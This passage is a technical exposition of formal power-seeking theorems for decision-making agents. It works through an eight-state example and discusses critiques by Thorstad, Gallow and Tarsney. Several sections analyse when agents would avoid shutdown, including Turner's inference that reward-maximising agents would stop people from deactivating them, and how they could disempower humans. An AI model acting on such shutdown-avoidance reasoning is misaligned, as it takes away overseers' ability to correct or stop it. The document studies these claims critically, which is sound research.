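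One advantage of empowerment over POWER is that it doesn't require a distribution over rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on which distribution is chosen, and that some distributions give even a dead end the most POWER. In the eight-state example, if the reward is always 1 on h and 0 elsewhere, POWER is 1 at h and 0 at the door. They then ask which comparisons still hold after shuffling the rewards among the states.

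## The argument that most goals favour keeping options open

POWER depends on the distribution over rewards, so a general claim that some actions leave more options open can't rest on one distribution. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reward function with all the others that assign the same rewards to different states. They conclude that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. For an agent that maximises its average reward, most also favour moving towards larger sets of states where it can settle. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls this theory the Orbital Markov Model and describes it as one of the most detailed theorems about power-seeking available.

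The argument for a single choice between two actions has four premises.

1. The agent acts optimally for its reward function.
2. The reward function may be any function of the states, and we count every arrangement of the same rewards over the states as one goal.
3. One action leaves at least as much open as the other, in the sense that its set of profiles contains a copy of the other action's set.
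4. The agent can reach the states that may follow either action only by taking one of the two.

So at least as many arrangements favour the action that leaves more options open as favour the other action. Bottlenecks matter to this argument because of the fourth premise.

### Optimality probability at the door

The optimality probability of an action a in state s is the chance that some optimal policy takes a there, when the reward function R is a random draw from a given distribution:

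P(s, a, γ) = P(some optimal policy for R at discount rate γ takes a in s)

Two actions can both be optimal, so these probabilities may add up to more than 1. If the distribution contains only one reward function, each probability is 0 or 1.

At the door d of the eight-state example, the agent chooses between x and y. The rewards on x, y and z are X, Y and Z, drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. We can divide the value of each course by γ/(1 − γ), the total discounted visits after the door.

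1. Going to x is then worth X.
2. Going to y and staying is worth Y. Going on to z is worth (1 − γ)Y + γZ, because the agent spends one step in y first.
3. The better of these two is W = Y + γ · max(Z − Y, 0).
4. X is uniform and independent of W, so the chance that X is at most W is the expected value of W.
5. The difference between Z and Y averages 1/3 in size and is positive half the time, so max(Z − Y, 0) averages 1/6.

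The move to y is therefore optimal with probability

1/2 + γ/6

This is 0.65 at γ = 0.9. It falls to 1/2 at γ = 0, where only the next state matters, and rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 1, where the agent has two places to settle from y and one from x.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues want a result that doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. They call the set of all ways to arrange a reward function's rewards among the states its orbit. With eight different rewards on eight states, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which we get by permuting the states in every reward function it contains.

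Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. To compare two quantities f₁ and f₂, such as the optimality probabilities of two actions, each member of the orbit votes for whichever is larger and abstains if they are equal. They write f₁ ≥most f₂ if, for every distribution D,

number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) ≥ number with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)

So f₁ must win or tie the vote, whichever rewards we start from. The table shows the vote at the door for three reward functions, with γ = 0.9.

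| Rewards | Votes for y | Votes for x | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one state, 0 on the rest | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 on one state, 1 on the rest | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3, …, 8 | 26,880 | 13,440 | 0 |

In the first row, a reward on y or z favours y, a reward on x favours x, and a reward anywhere else makes no difference after the door. In the second row, a zero on x favours y. A zero on y favours x, because the agent would lose a step of reward passing through y to reach z. With a zero on z, the agent can get the full reward by staying in either x or y. Equal numbers of goals in this row favour x and y, so "most" in the formal sense can mean exactly half of the goals that favour either one.

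We can find the vote for any three rewards a < b < c by going through the six ways to assign them to x, y and z.

| Reward on x | Number of arrangements | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | y |
| c | 2 | x |
| b, with c on y | 1 | y |
| b, with c on z | 1 | y if γ > (b − a)/(c − a), x if γ is smaller |

The move to y is optimal in three or four of the six arrangements. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, all six arrangements are equally likely, so the probability that y is optimal lies between 1/2 and 2/3 whatever that distribution is. For the uniform distribution, (b − a)/(c − a) is uniform between 0 and 1, so y is optimal in the last arrangement with probability γ and overall with probability 3/6 + γ/6, as before.

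Two majorities don't have to consist of the same goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if most distributions give one state less POWER than a second, and most give the second less than a third, it doesn't follow that most do both.

### When one set contains a copy of another

A permutation φ of the states acts on a profile by moving the entry for each state s to φ(s). Turner and colleagues consider permutations that swap some pairs of states and leave the rest alone, so applying φ twice restores the original profile. A set of profiles B contains a copy of a set A if such a permutation turns every profile in A into a profile in B.

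At the door, A contains one profile, with 1 visit to d and γ/(1 − γ) visits to x. Swapping x and y turns it into the profile for going to y and staying there, which belongs to B, the set for the move to y. B also contains the profile for going on to z, so it contains a copy of A with x and y swapped, plus one more profile.

Let F(s) be the set of profiles from s, and F_nd(s) the non-dominated ones. Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states:

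If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

The proposition applies to y and x, since swapping them turns "stay in x" into "stay in y". It doesn't apply to d and y when γ is below 1. An agent in y can spend all its discounted time in one state, but an agent at d spends its first step at the door, so F(d) has no such profile. With uniform rewards, d still has more POWER than y at any γ strictly between 0 and 1, but the proposition doesn't extend this result to most reward distributions.

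Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. Suppose the set of profiles from s for policies that take a contains a copy of the set for policies that take a′.

- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states that may follow a or a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one, in s, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

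Both conditions hold at the door, and both conclusions hold for every γ from 0 to 1. By the same proposition, the reverse inequalities fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if the set for a includes a non-dominated profile outside the copy. The profile ending in z is one. But a failed reverse inequality only guarantees that the larger set wins some votes outright. It can still draw others, as the second row of the voting table shows.

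### The swapping proof

The proof matches every goal that favours the smaller set with a goal that favours the larger one. Suppose x has reward 1, y has 0.2 and z has 0.6, with γ = 0.9. Going to x is worth 1 per visit, and the best course through y is worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, so x is better. Swapping the rewards on x and y makes going to x worth 0.2 and staying in y worth 1, so y is better.

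To see that this always works, let best(A, r) be the highest value of any profile in A under rewards r. Let φA and φr be what we get by permuting the states in A and in r. Permuting both leaves every value unchanged. If r favours A, then

best(B, φr) ≥ best(φA, φr) = best(A, r) > best(B, r) ≥ best(φA, r) = best(A, φr)

Both "≥" steps hold because B contains φA. The strict inequality is the assumption that r favours A, and the last equality holds because φ is its own inverse. The permuted rewards therefore favour B. Being its own inverse, φ also sends different reward functions to different reward functions, so at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

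The swap doesn't turn every goal that favours y into one that favours x. If x has reward 0.5, y has 0 and z has 1, the agent goes through y to z both before and after the swap. Because of goals like this one, more goals favour y than x. The proof for POWER uses the same swap, but with averages over a distribution of reward functions in place of the values for one reward function.

### Where the bottleneck enters

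The inequalities above compare A only with B, but an optimal action has to be at least as good as every alternative. An agent at the door must go to x or y, so it has no other alternatives, but an agent in s0 can also stay home.

Lemma E.49 covers an agent that has not yet reached the choice. It starts in s, and the two actions belong to a possibly different state s′. The lemma assumes the two-action bottleneck condition from the earlier definitions, which holds for s0 and the door. The swap must also leave all other states where they are. The lemma then gives, for every γ from 0 to 1,

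P(profiles from s that fit a′ at s′) ≤most P(profiles from s that fit a at s′)

where the left-hand set includes only non-dominated profiles. Each probability is the chance that at least one profile in the set is optimal.

A policy specifies an action at the door even if the agent never reaches it, so staying home is compatible with either choice there. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the probabilities are 1/2 for x and 3/4 for y, and each includes the 1/4 of goals for which staying home is best.

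The proof uses the bottleneck assumption to handle the other alternatives. If a policy takes neither action at s′, its profile can't include visits to any of the states that may follow them, so the swap doesn't change the profile. For example, suppose that going through the door to x is at least as good as staying home. After we swap the rewards on x and y, going through the door to y has the value that going to x had before, and the value of staying home is unchanged. Going to y is therefore at least as good as staying home.

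Now add a back door, an action in h that leads to x. The agent can go from s0 through h to x, which gives the profile

s0: 1, h: γ, x: γ²/(1 − γ)

This profile avoids the door but visits x. Swapping x and y turns it into a profile for going from s0 through h to y, which no policy can produce. The swap therefore changes the set of alternatives, so this step of the proof fails. The profile also breaks the copy condition as the lemma states it, because it fits either choice at the door. Proposition 6.9 still applies to an agent already at d, because the agent can't get back to h.

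The conclusion happens to hold despite this back door. Suppose one state has a reward of 1, the rest have 0, and only courses that go through d count. A reward on y or z still favours turning to y. A reward on x favours neither turn, because the agent reaches x a step sooner through h than through d, so two rewards favour turning to y and none favours the other turn.

If the back door leads from h to y instead, the conclusion fails too. Rewards on y and z now favour the route through h, while a reward on x still requires going through the door and turning to x. One of these rewards therefore favours turning to x at the door, and none favours turning to y. The majority is the same if courses that avoid the door are counted on both sides, as in the lemma. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going through the door to x is optimal with probability 0.25, and going through it to y, with or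 without continuing to z, is optimal with probability about 0.24. A route around a bottleneck can therefore reverse which choice most goals favour at the bottleneck without changing the choice itself.

### Where the agent ends up

Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover the agent's first choice in s0. Staying home puts all the visits after the first on a single state, while every path through a corridor spreads them over several, so the corridors' sets contain no copy of the set for staying home. Turner and colleagues' other result covers this choice by ignoring the states the agent passes through on the way.

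Theorem 6.13 uses the recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of these distributions available from s. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and neither set shares any state with the remaining non-dominated distributions. Then

P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

where each probability is the chance that a distribution in the set gives the highest long-run average reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which extends the theory to other ways of making decisions, summarises the 2021 results as situations where a larger set of profiles tends to be optimal over a smaller one.

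From s0, let D′ contain only settling in h, and let D contain settling in x, y or z. Swapping h and x gives the required copy of D′ within D, and there are no other non-dominated distributions to check. The theorem then says that in no orbit do more arrangements of the rewards favour settling at home than favour settling beyond the door. A direct count gives a stronger result when the rewards on all the states are different. Each of the four places to settle is then best equally often across the orbit, so the agent's best long-run place is beyond the door in three quarters of the arrangements.

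For γ below 1 with uniform rewards, we can calculate the probability that going through the door is optimal as we did for y. It equals the expected value per visit of the best course through the door:

(1 − γ) · 2/3 + γ(1 − γ) · 1/2 + γ² · POWER(d, γ)

The terms come from the better of the two corridors, the door itself and everything beyond it.

| γ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
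| Probability that going through the door is optimal | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.750 |

The dip in the middle occurs because an agent with γ = 0.5 gives much of its weight to the door's reward, which it can't choose.

The restriction to average reward matters more for some other goals. Suppose the corridors lead to a porch, the porch leads to the door, and each reward function is 0 on one state and 1 on the rest. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the function with its zero on h favours leaving, while the two with their zeros on the porch and the door favour staying home. For an agent that maximises average reward, a brief loss at the porch or the door has no weight, so only the function with its zero on h favours either choice, and it favours leaving. Turner and colleagues leave to future work the connection between average reward and discount rates close to 1.

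*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) develops a parallel theory for finite decision trees, in which a goal assigns utility only to the final outcome. The eight-state example nearly fits this form as γ approaches 1, because rewards collected along the way then only break ties between places where the agent could settle.

Theorem 6.13 describes where agents tend to end up but not which action they take first. With two corridors and γ approaching 1, each corridor is the optimal first move for 3/8 of goals, and home is optimal for 1/4. With six corridors, each corridor would be optimal for only 1/8 of goals, so home would be the most common single first move, although three quarters of goals would still lead the agent through the door.

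The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a move from d towards y slips one time in ten and lands the agent in x. In the long run, trying for y gets the agent 0.9 · max(Y, Z) + 0.1 · X, which beats X exactly when max(Y, Z) does, so the probability is still 2/3. But every way of settling after this move now involves two states, so the set no longer contains a copy of settling in x, and the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the required similarity hard to satisfy, but they expect the similarity to be common in environments with repeated structure, such as several similar rooms.

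### Two claims about the door

In the eight-state example, it is easy to confuse the claim that most goals lead through the door with the claim that most goals favour y, the move that leaves more options open, once the agent is at the door. From s0, three quarters of goals lead through the door as γ approaches 1. At the door, two thirds favour y. These fractions can vary independently, as the table shows for uniform rewards and γ approaching 1.

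| Environment | Goals that lead through the door | Goals that favour y at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Nine more places like h | 3/13 | 2/3 |
| Without z | 2/3 | 1/2 |

With ten homes, most goals don't lead through the door, but the choice at the door is unchanged. Without z, most goals still lead through the door, but neither move there leaves more options open. The first claim depends on how the places to settle in front of the door compare with those beyond it, and the second depends on how two groups beyond the door compare with each other.

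The door d is a strict bottleneck for {x, y, z} in all three environments, so being a bottleneck doesn't determine either share. But it does mean that all goals for which x, y or z is the best place to settle require going through d. If s0 had separate actions leading straight to x, y and z instead of the corridors, each of the four places to settle would be optimal for a quarter of goals, and no first move would be optimal for a majority of them.

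A back door from h to x weakens this agreement. The best route still goes through the door for the half of goals for which y or z is best, but for the quarter for which x is best, it can go either way, depending on the rewards along each route. The share of goals whose best route goes through the door falls from 0.75 to about 0.62.

Neither claim implies that the door is valuable in itself. An agent that wants to settle in x goes through d only because it has to, and would reach x sooner if it could skip d. Passing through d also cuts off the agent's access to h, which reduces its POWER. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking actions relative to the alternatives, so entering a corridor counts as seeking more POWER than going to h, even though both moves reduce it.

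### When seeking POWER is a detour

Defining POWER as an average of optimal values does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

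We can reproduce these numbers by adding one action, from x to y, to the eight-state example. From x, the agent can now settle in x, y or z, so the POWER of x approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. From y, it can settle in y or z, so the POWER of y still approaches 2/3. But an agent at the door should go to x only if x has the highest reward of the three, which happens for one goal in three. If y is best, it should go straight to y. If z is best, going through x would delay its arrival by a step, which it would spend in x instead of z.

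The two measures disagree because POWER averages how well the agent can do from a state, while optimality probability is how often moving there is at least as good as the alternative. An agent in x can settle wherever an agent in y can, and it does better when x is best. When x isn't best, the agent loses very little by going there, but even a small loss makes the move suboptimal.

The copy condition fails here because no swap of pairs matches the two sets of profiles. The set for y contains "stay in y" and "go on to z", and the set for x contains "stay in x" and "go on to y", which have the same form. Matching them requires sending both y to x and z to y. A permutation that cycles the three states would do this, but it doesn't undo itself, so the last equality in the swapping proof fails. The result therefore depends on swapping in pairs.

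Theorem 6.13 still holds here, but it doesn't help compare going to x with going to y. The agent can settle anywhere after going to x that it could after going to y, so it can end up in the larger set without going to x. Turner and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to forks, where two actions lead to sets of long-run distributions with no members in common. At a fork where one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to be optimal for average reward and to seek POWER. The original choice at the door is such a fork. They suggest that forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

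Overlap also affects their example of a robot crossing a room with a vase. They cite Proposition 6.9 to suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the available options. But a robot that leaves the vase intact can still break it later. If there are as many places to settle with the vase broken as with it intact, then for half of goals the best long-run state has a broken vase, and a robot with such a goal might as well break it now if it is on the way.

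The obvious swap, which exchanges each state where the vase is intact for the same position with the vase broken, also fails for this example. Every profile starts with a visit to the current state, so the proposition requires the swap to leave that state unchanged. But if the robot can return to its current position after breaking the vase, the swap exchanges the current state for the one with the vase broken.

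### The shutdown application

The best-known application concerns an agent that people can switch off. It is based on Corollary 6.14, which applies Theorem 6.13 to a single state where the agent can stay. If the agent can also settle in at least one other state, then for most reward functions it does at least as well on average by ending up somewhere other than the given state. If it can settle in at least two others, it is false that for most reward functions the agent does at least as well on average by ending up in the given state.

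Turner and colleagues apply this corollary to shutdown by representing shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The corollary is weak for ordinary states, because a robot may pass through the middle of a room many times without settling there. But an agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so if it would do better by ending up elsewhere, it must never enter. In Pac-Man, where being caught ends the game, they conclude that moving straight into a ghost tends not to be optimal for average reward, even though most of the reward functions do not resemble the game's score. They infer that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible.

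If h represents shutdown in the eight-state example, three quarters of goals favour avoiding it. The same is true of x and z, since each is best for a quarter of goals. The corollary implies that any one place to settle is unlikely to be the best of many, and this includes shutdown if we represent it as a single state. It doesn't identify anything special about being switched off.

This result needs several conditions. The agent must maximise average reward, because with discounting, the states it passes through on the way to the alternatives can matter, as the porch did. It must also be able to settle in the alternatives with certainty. If it had an unavoidable 1% chance of shutdown on every step, it would eventually be in the terminal state under every policy, and all policies would have the same average reward. Finally, at least one other route must avoid h permanently. If every route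 eventually led to h, avoiding shutdown would only postpone it, and the agent would gain nothing in the long run.

The corollary concerns a single terminal state, and splitting that state into several changes the count, as in the earlier dispute over Pac-Man's end states. If ten shutdown states replaced h, all reachable from s0, 10/13 of goals would favour some form of shutdown over going through the door. This does not happen in Pac-Man when a ghost is right next to the player, because moving into the ghost leads to only one "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes available, including other ways for the game to end.

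## Whether the argument applies to actual agents

The theorems count goals, so to predict what a particular agent will do at the door d, we also need to know how likely it is to have each goal and how well it pursues the goal it has. We need a model that includes other people to predict what happens to them.

### Goals that designers choose

The theorems count every arrangement of the same rewards equally, but designers don't assign rewards to states at random. Suppose they want the agent to settle in x. With probability q they succeed, and the reward is 1 on x and 0 elsewhere. Otherwise the agent's rewards are independent uniform draws, as before. The table gives the probability that each move at the door is optimal as γ approaches 1.

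| q | Move to x | Move to y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

If the designers succeed more than one time in four, x is therefore more likely to be optimal than y at the door. The theorem still holds for this distribution. Its orbit has eight members, one for each state the designers could have aimed at, and y is more likely to be optimal than x in all of them except the one the designers actually produced.

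Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and that counting permutations leaves those choices out. He calls this problem designer neutrality. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds an analogy in which he can help an old woman cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these actions at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the permutations of these values across the four actions favour a crime, but the number of crimes available does little to make him likely to commit one.

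The usual reply is that designers may not get the goal they aim for. Thorstad accepts this and describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Such cases are a reason to lower q, but they don't show that the remaining goals are evenly spread. The agent learned to value keys because keys had been useful in training. If every failed attempt at x produced an agent that wanted z, designers would need to succeed half the time, rather than a quarter, to overturn the majority.

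### What training leaves open behind a bottleneck

We can give a better reply using bottlenecks. Suppose designers train the agent with the door locked. Training fixes its reward for home at r, but the agent never visits x, y or z. If its rewards for those three states are independent uniform draws, then as γ approaches 1, it goes through the door whenever at least one of them exceeds r, which happens with probability 1 − r³.

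The probability of leaving home is 0.875 when r = 0.5 and 0.271 when r = 0.9, so training the agent to value home highly can make it unlikely to leave. But two thirds of the agents that leave still go to y, whatever r is. Training on the states before a bottleneck can therefore change how many goals lead the agent through it without changing where most of those goals lead afterwards.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that rewards beyond the bottleneck are independent of what the agent learned before it. An agent that has learned to value a feature of the states before the bottleneck will probably value the same feature in the states beyond it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the range of errors in what systems learn to value narrows as they train on more varied data. As evidence that language models understand what people want, it reports that GPT-4o, when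 asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find the optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimal agent with any decision rule that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function. Let A and B be sets of outcomes. Some values of θ may make the rule more likely to produce an outcome in A than one in B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every such θ into one that makes B more likely than A.

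If it is, at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. The proof matches parameters in pairs, as the swapping proof did, but doesn't require the agent to be optimal. If n different permutations work, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, then at least n times as many members favour B as favour A.

At the door, let A be settling in x and B be settling in y or z. If the agent cares only about where it settles, we can swap x with either y or z, so n = 2 and the vote is at least two to one for B. If γ is below 1, the guarantee drops to one to one, as in the earlier vote with a single zero.

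Turner and Tadepalli consider several rules, most of them with one outcome or action in A and more than one in B.

| Decision rule | Retargetable from A to B? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | Yes | Swapping rewards swaps the choice |
| Choose an outcome uniformly at random | Yes | B is always more likely because it is larger |
| Try actions, estimate their rewards, then pick the best | Yes | With enough trials it finds the best action |
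| Always choose A | No | No parameter changes the choice |

The conclusion depends on whether the rule responds to rewards on actions or on outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions. If every action except climbing down leads to death, a rule that is retargetable over actions tends to pick one of the other four, which kills the player, whereas a rule that is retargetable over later outcomes tends to pick climbing down, because survival leads to many more outcomes.

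The vote also counts the goals for which each move is likelier, not how often the agent makes that move. Suppose an agent at the door goes to x out of habit with probability 0.4 and otherwise makes the optimal move. As γ approaches 1, y is optimal for two thirds of goals, and for each of these the agent goes to y with probability 0.6. The vote is two to one for y, but across all goals the agent goes to y only 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of the time. If the probability of acting from habit is above 0.5, x is the likelier move for every goal and the rule is no longer retargetable.

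The argument still needs a bottleneck even if the agent isn't optimal. In the earlier example with a back door from h to y, no goal that rewards a single state makes the agent turn to y at the door, so no permutation can retarget it from one turn to the other. Permutations can still retarget where it settles.

### What retargetability leaves open about training

A learning algorithm can respond only to rewards it finds. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Changing the rewards in other rooms therefore can't change what it does. They expect Go-Explore, which returns to promising states it has already found and explores from there, to be much more retargetable.

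Likewise, rewards at the far end of the chain of 20 one-way doors described earlier would almost never affect a learner that explores at random. If a bottleneck blocks exploration, the agent won't show the tendency the theorems describe until it learns to get through.

Turner and Tadepalli give a semi-formal argument for an algorithm that explores a few more rooms. The agent gets a different positive reward for each item it holds at the end. In the first room it can get only a key, and in the others it can also get a sword. If it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for key and sword should make it leave. The swap may not be necessary, because their list of possible endings includes holding both items. An agent that chose the best ending it had found would then leave for every such reward function.

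Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and that different rewards will give agents different internal goals. Thorstad objects that these claims go well beyond the formal results. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that a trained agent need not pursue the reward it was trained on. They list cases where their results give no cause for concern, including an agent whose goals match human interests and one whose decisions are not retargetable. Their extension therefore shows that the argument does not require an optimal learner, but someone still has to establish how a given training process responds to changes in its rewards.

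### What follows if goals really are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He separates the claim that having power would be useful from the claim that pursuing it would be rational, which arguments about power often merge. Whether pursuing power is rational also depends on what it would require, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. The earlier detour from the door through x to y illustrates this difference formally, since x had more POWER but most goals favoured going straight to y.

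Gallow counts an act as convergent if a random agent chooses it with probability above 1/n, where n is the number of acts available. This is a weak test. In the eight-state example, each corridor is the best first move for 3/8 of goals as γ approaches 1, which is above 1/3, so both pass. Adding nine more places like home gives the agent 12 first moves. Each corridor is then best for only 3/26 of goals (11.5%), but both still pass because the threshold has fallen to 1/12 (8.3%), even though staying out of both is best for ten goals in 13.

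Using this test, he finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The third agrees with the majority for y at the door. We can illustrate the first with uniform rewards and three options: settle in h, settle in x, or take a gamble that puts the agent permanently in y or z with equal probability. The gamble is best with probability 7/24, or about 0.29, which is below 1/3 because averaging two rewards makes a very high value less likely.

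Gallow finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that these results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent machines would be catastrophic by default.

His second bias is also open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The theorems about MDPs don't address this question because they assume one fixed reward function, so applying them to an agent whose goals may change requires another premise. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that these arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal. In an MDP, we can say that an action promotes a goal if it leads to a higher best achievable value, but this assumes that the agent then acts optimally.

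### A partial defence of convergence

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a limited version of the claim in reply to Gallow and Thorstad. His random agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes. Its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. He measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

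If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position that offers more. Suppose one position lets the agent settle in x, y or z and another only in y or z. The agent strictly prefers the first when x is best, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it is indifferent and picks between them at random, so it chooses the first position with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

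The detour gave the opposite result for the same two sets of places to settle. Tarsney's agent loses nothing by taking an extra step, but with discounting, even one extra step makes an otherwise indifferent agent prefer the direct route.

The extra options can also be worth a risk. An agent that values x at 1, y and z at 0.5 and home at 0 would accept up to an even chance of ending up at home to have x available. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent can improve on any lottery in the smaller set whatever it wants, so a random agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may give an agent roughly this advantage, although he acknowledges that this involves considerable idealisation.

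He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. The proof uses two kinds of control. Applied to the four places to settle, the first kind lets the agent rule out one place and land in each of the others with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of one place to 1/2 and land in each of the others with probability 1/6.

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one place | Favour one place |
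|---|---|---|
| 0 for one place, 1 for the rest | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 for one place, 0 for the rest | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Independent and uniform, on average | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The two positions tie when we average over uniformly distributed utilities, as POWER would. To predict which kind of control an agent will choose, we need to know something about its goals.

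Tarsney argues that this matters less for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever its utilities. In a world where no one can come close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices, he thinks convergence may have relatively little predictive value. He does not argue that real agents will have random goals.

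### Other people's options

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems can't establish this, because the model contains only one agent.

The theorems don't account for the agent's effect on other people. Suppose a person is waiting in s0 when the agent leaves through a corridor. In one version of the environment, the corridors stay open, and in another, they close behind the agent and the person can only go home. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the person's POWER stays at 4/5 in the first version and falls to 1/2 in the second. The theorems give the same results for both versions because the agent has the same profiles in each. In the second version, the person's loss is the same whether the agent turns to x or y at the door, so the turn that keeps more options open does no extra harm.

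Tarsney gives an example where power is not rivalrous at all, in which a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each can bring about any outcome, so all of them have absolute power at once. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

The conflict is direct in the case of shutdown. If a person can reliably send the agent to the shutdown state h, the agent can't reliably avoid h. An agent that makes sure it can avoid h therefore takes away the person's option to shut it down, even if it leaves all the person's other options alone.

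Losing one option is far from losing control of the future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes among the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. It argues that the theorems bear mainly on shutdown avoidance, which would matter once an agent was already trying to disempower people but doesn't show that an agent would try. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about how far agents pursue power, arguing that a country that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, because it may also give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

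### Shutdown regions with many states

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also covers the case where designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other set of profiles the agent could choose, so the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

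If we remove corridor v from the eight-state example and replace h with a Dreamland of five states, each course through u and d to x, y or z has a matching course through the five dream states. That is enough to ensure that, at every discount rate, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour entering Dreamland as favour entering u. We have to remove v because otherwise the agent could reach the door without using u, and the bottleneck condition for comparing u with Dreamland would fail.

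Thorstad sees a dilemma. If the count of goals predicts behaviour, designers can make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states doesn't predict behaviour, so we can't use it to predict that agents avoid shutdown. In the example, as γ approaches 1, Dreamland is the best place to settle for 5/8 of goals if the rewards on its states are independent, but for only 1/4 if every goal gives all five states the same reward.

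Turner's earlier reply about Pac-Man, that the agent's inputs determine which states are distinct, doesn't resolve this, because five dream states can produce five different inputs and still be equally good for an agent that cares about something outside Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could accept that dream states are equally good under most realistic goals, but argue that the alternatives to shutdown differ in ways that matter for those goals. That seems the best answer, but it replaces the even count over permutations with a claim about what real agents want.

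### Agents that already accept shutdown

An agent that accepts shutdown in tests may not accept it elsewhere. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask when this behaviour persists after a small change in the environment. They represent shutdown by a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. They call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose value is within ε of optimal at every state reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average from any starting state.

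If h is shutdown, the one-way eight-state example can't meet this definition, because an agent in x can never reach h. Suppose instead that x and z have actions leading back to s0, and that the reward is 1 on h and 0 elsewhere. The longest direct trip takes four steps, from a corridor through d, x and s0 to h. For small enough ε, near-optimal policies take only slightly longer, so the environment is (5, ε)-safe.

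Gunter and colleagues measure the size of a change with a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { c_R · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) }

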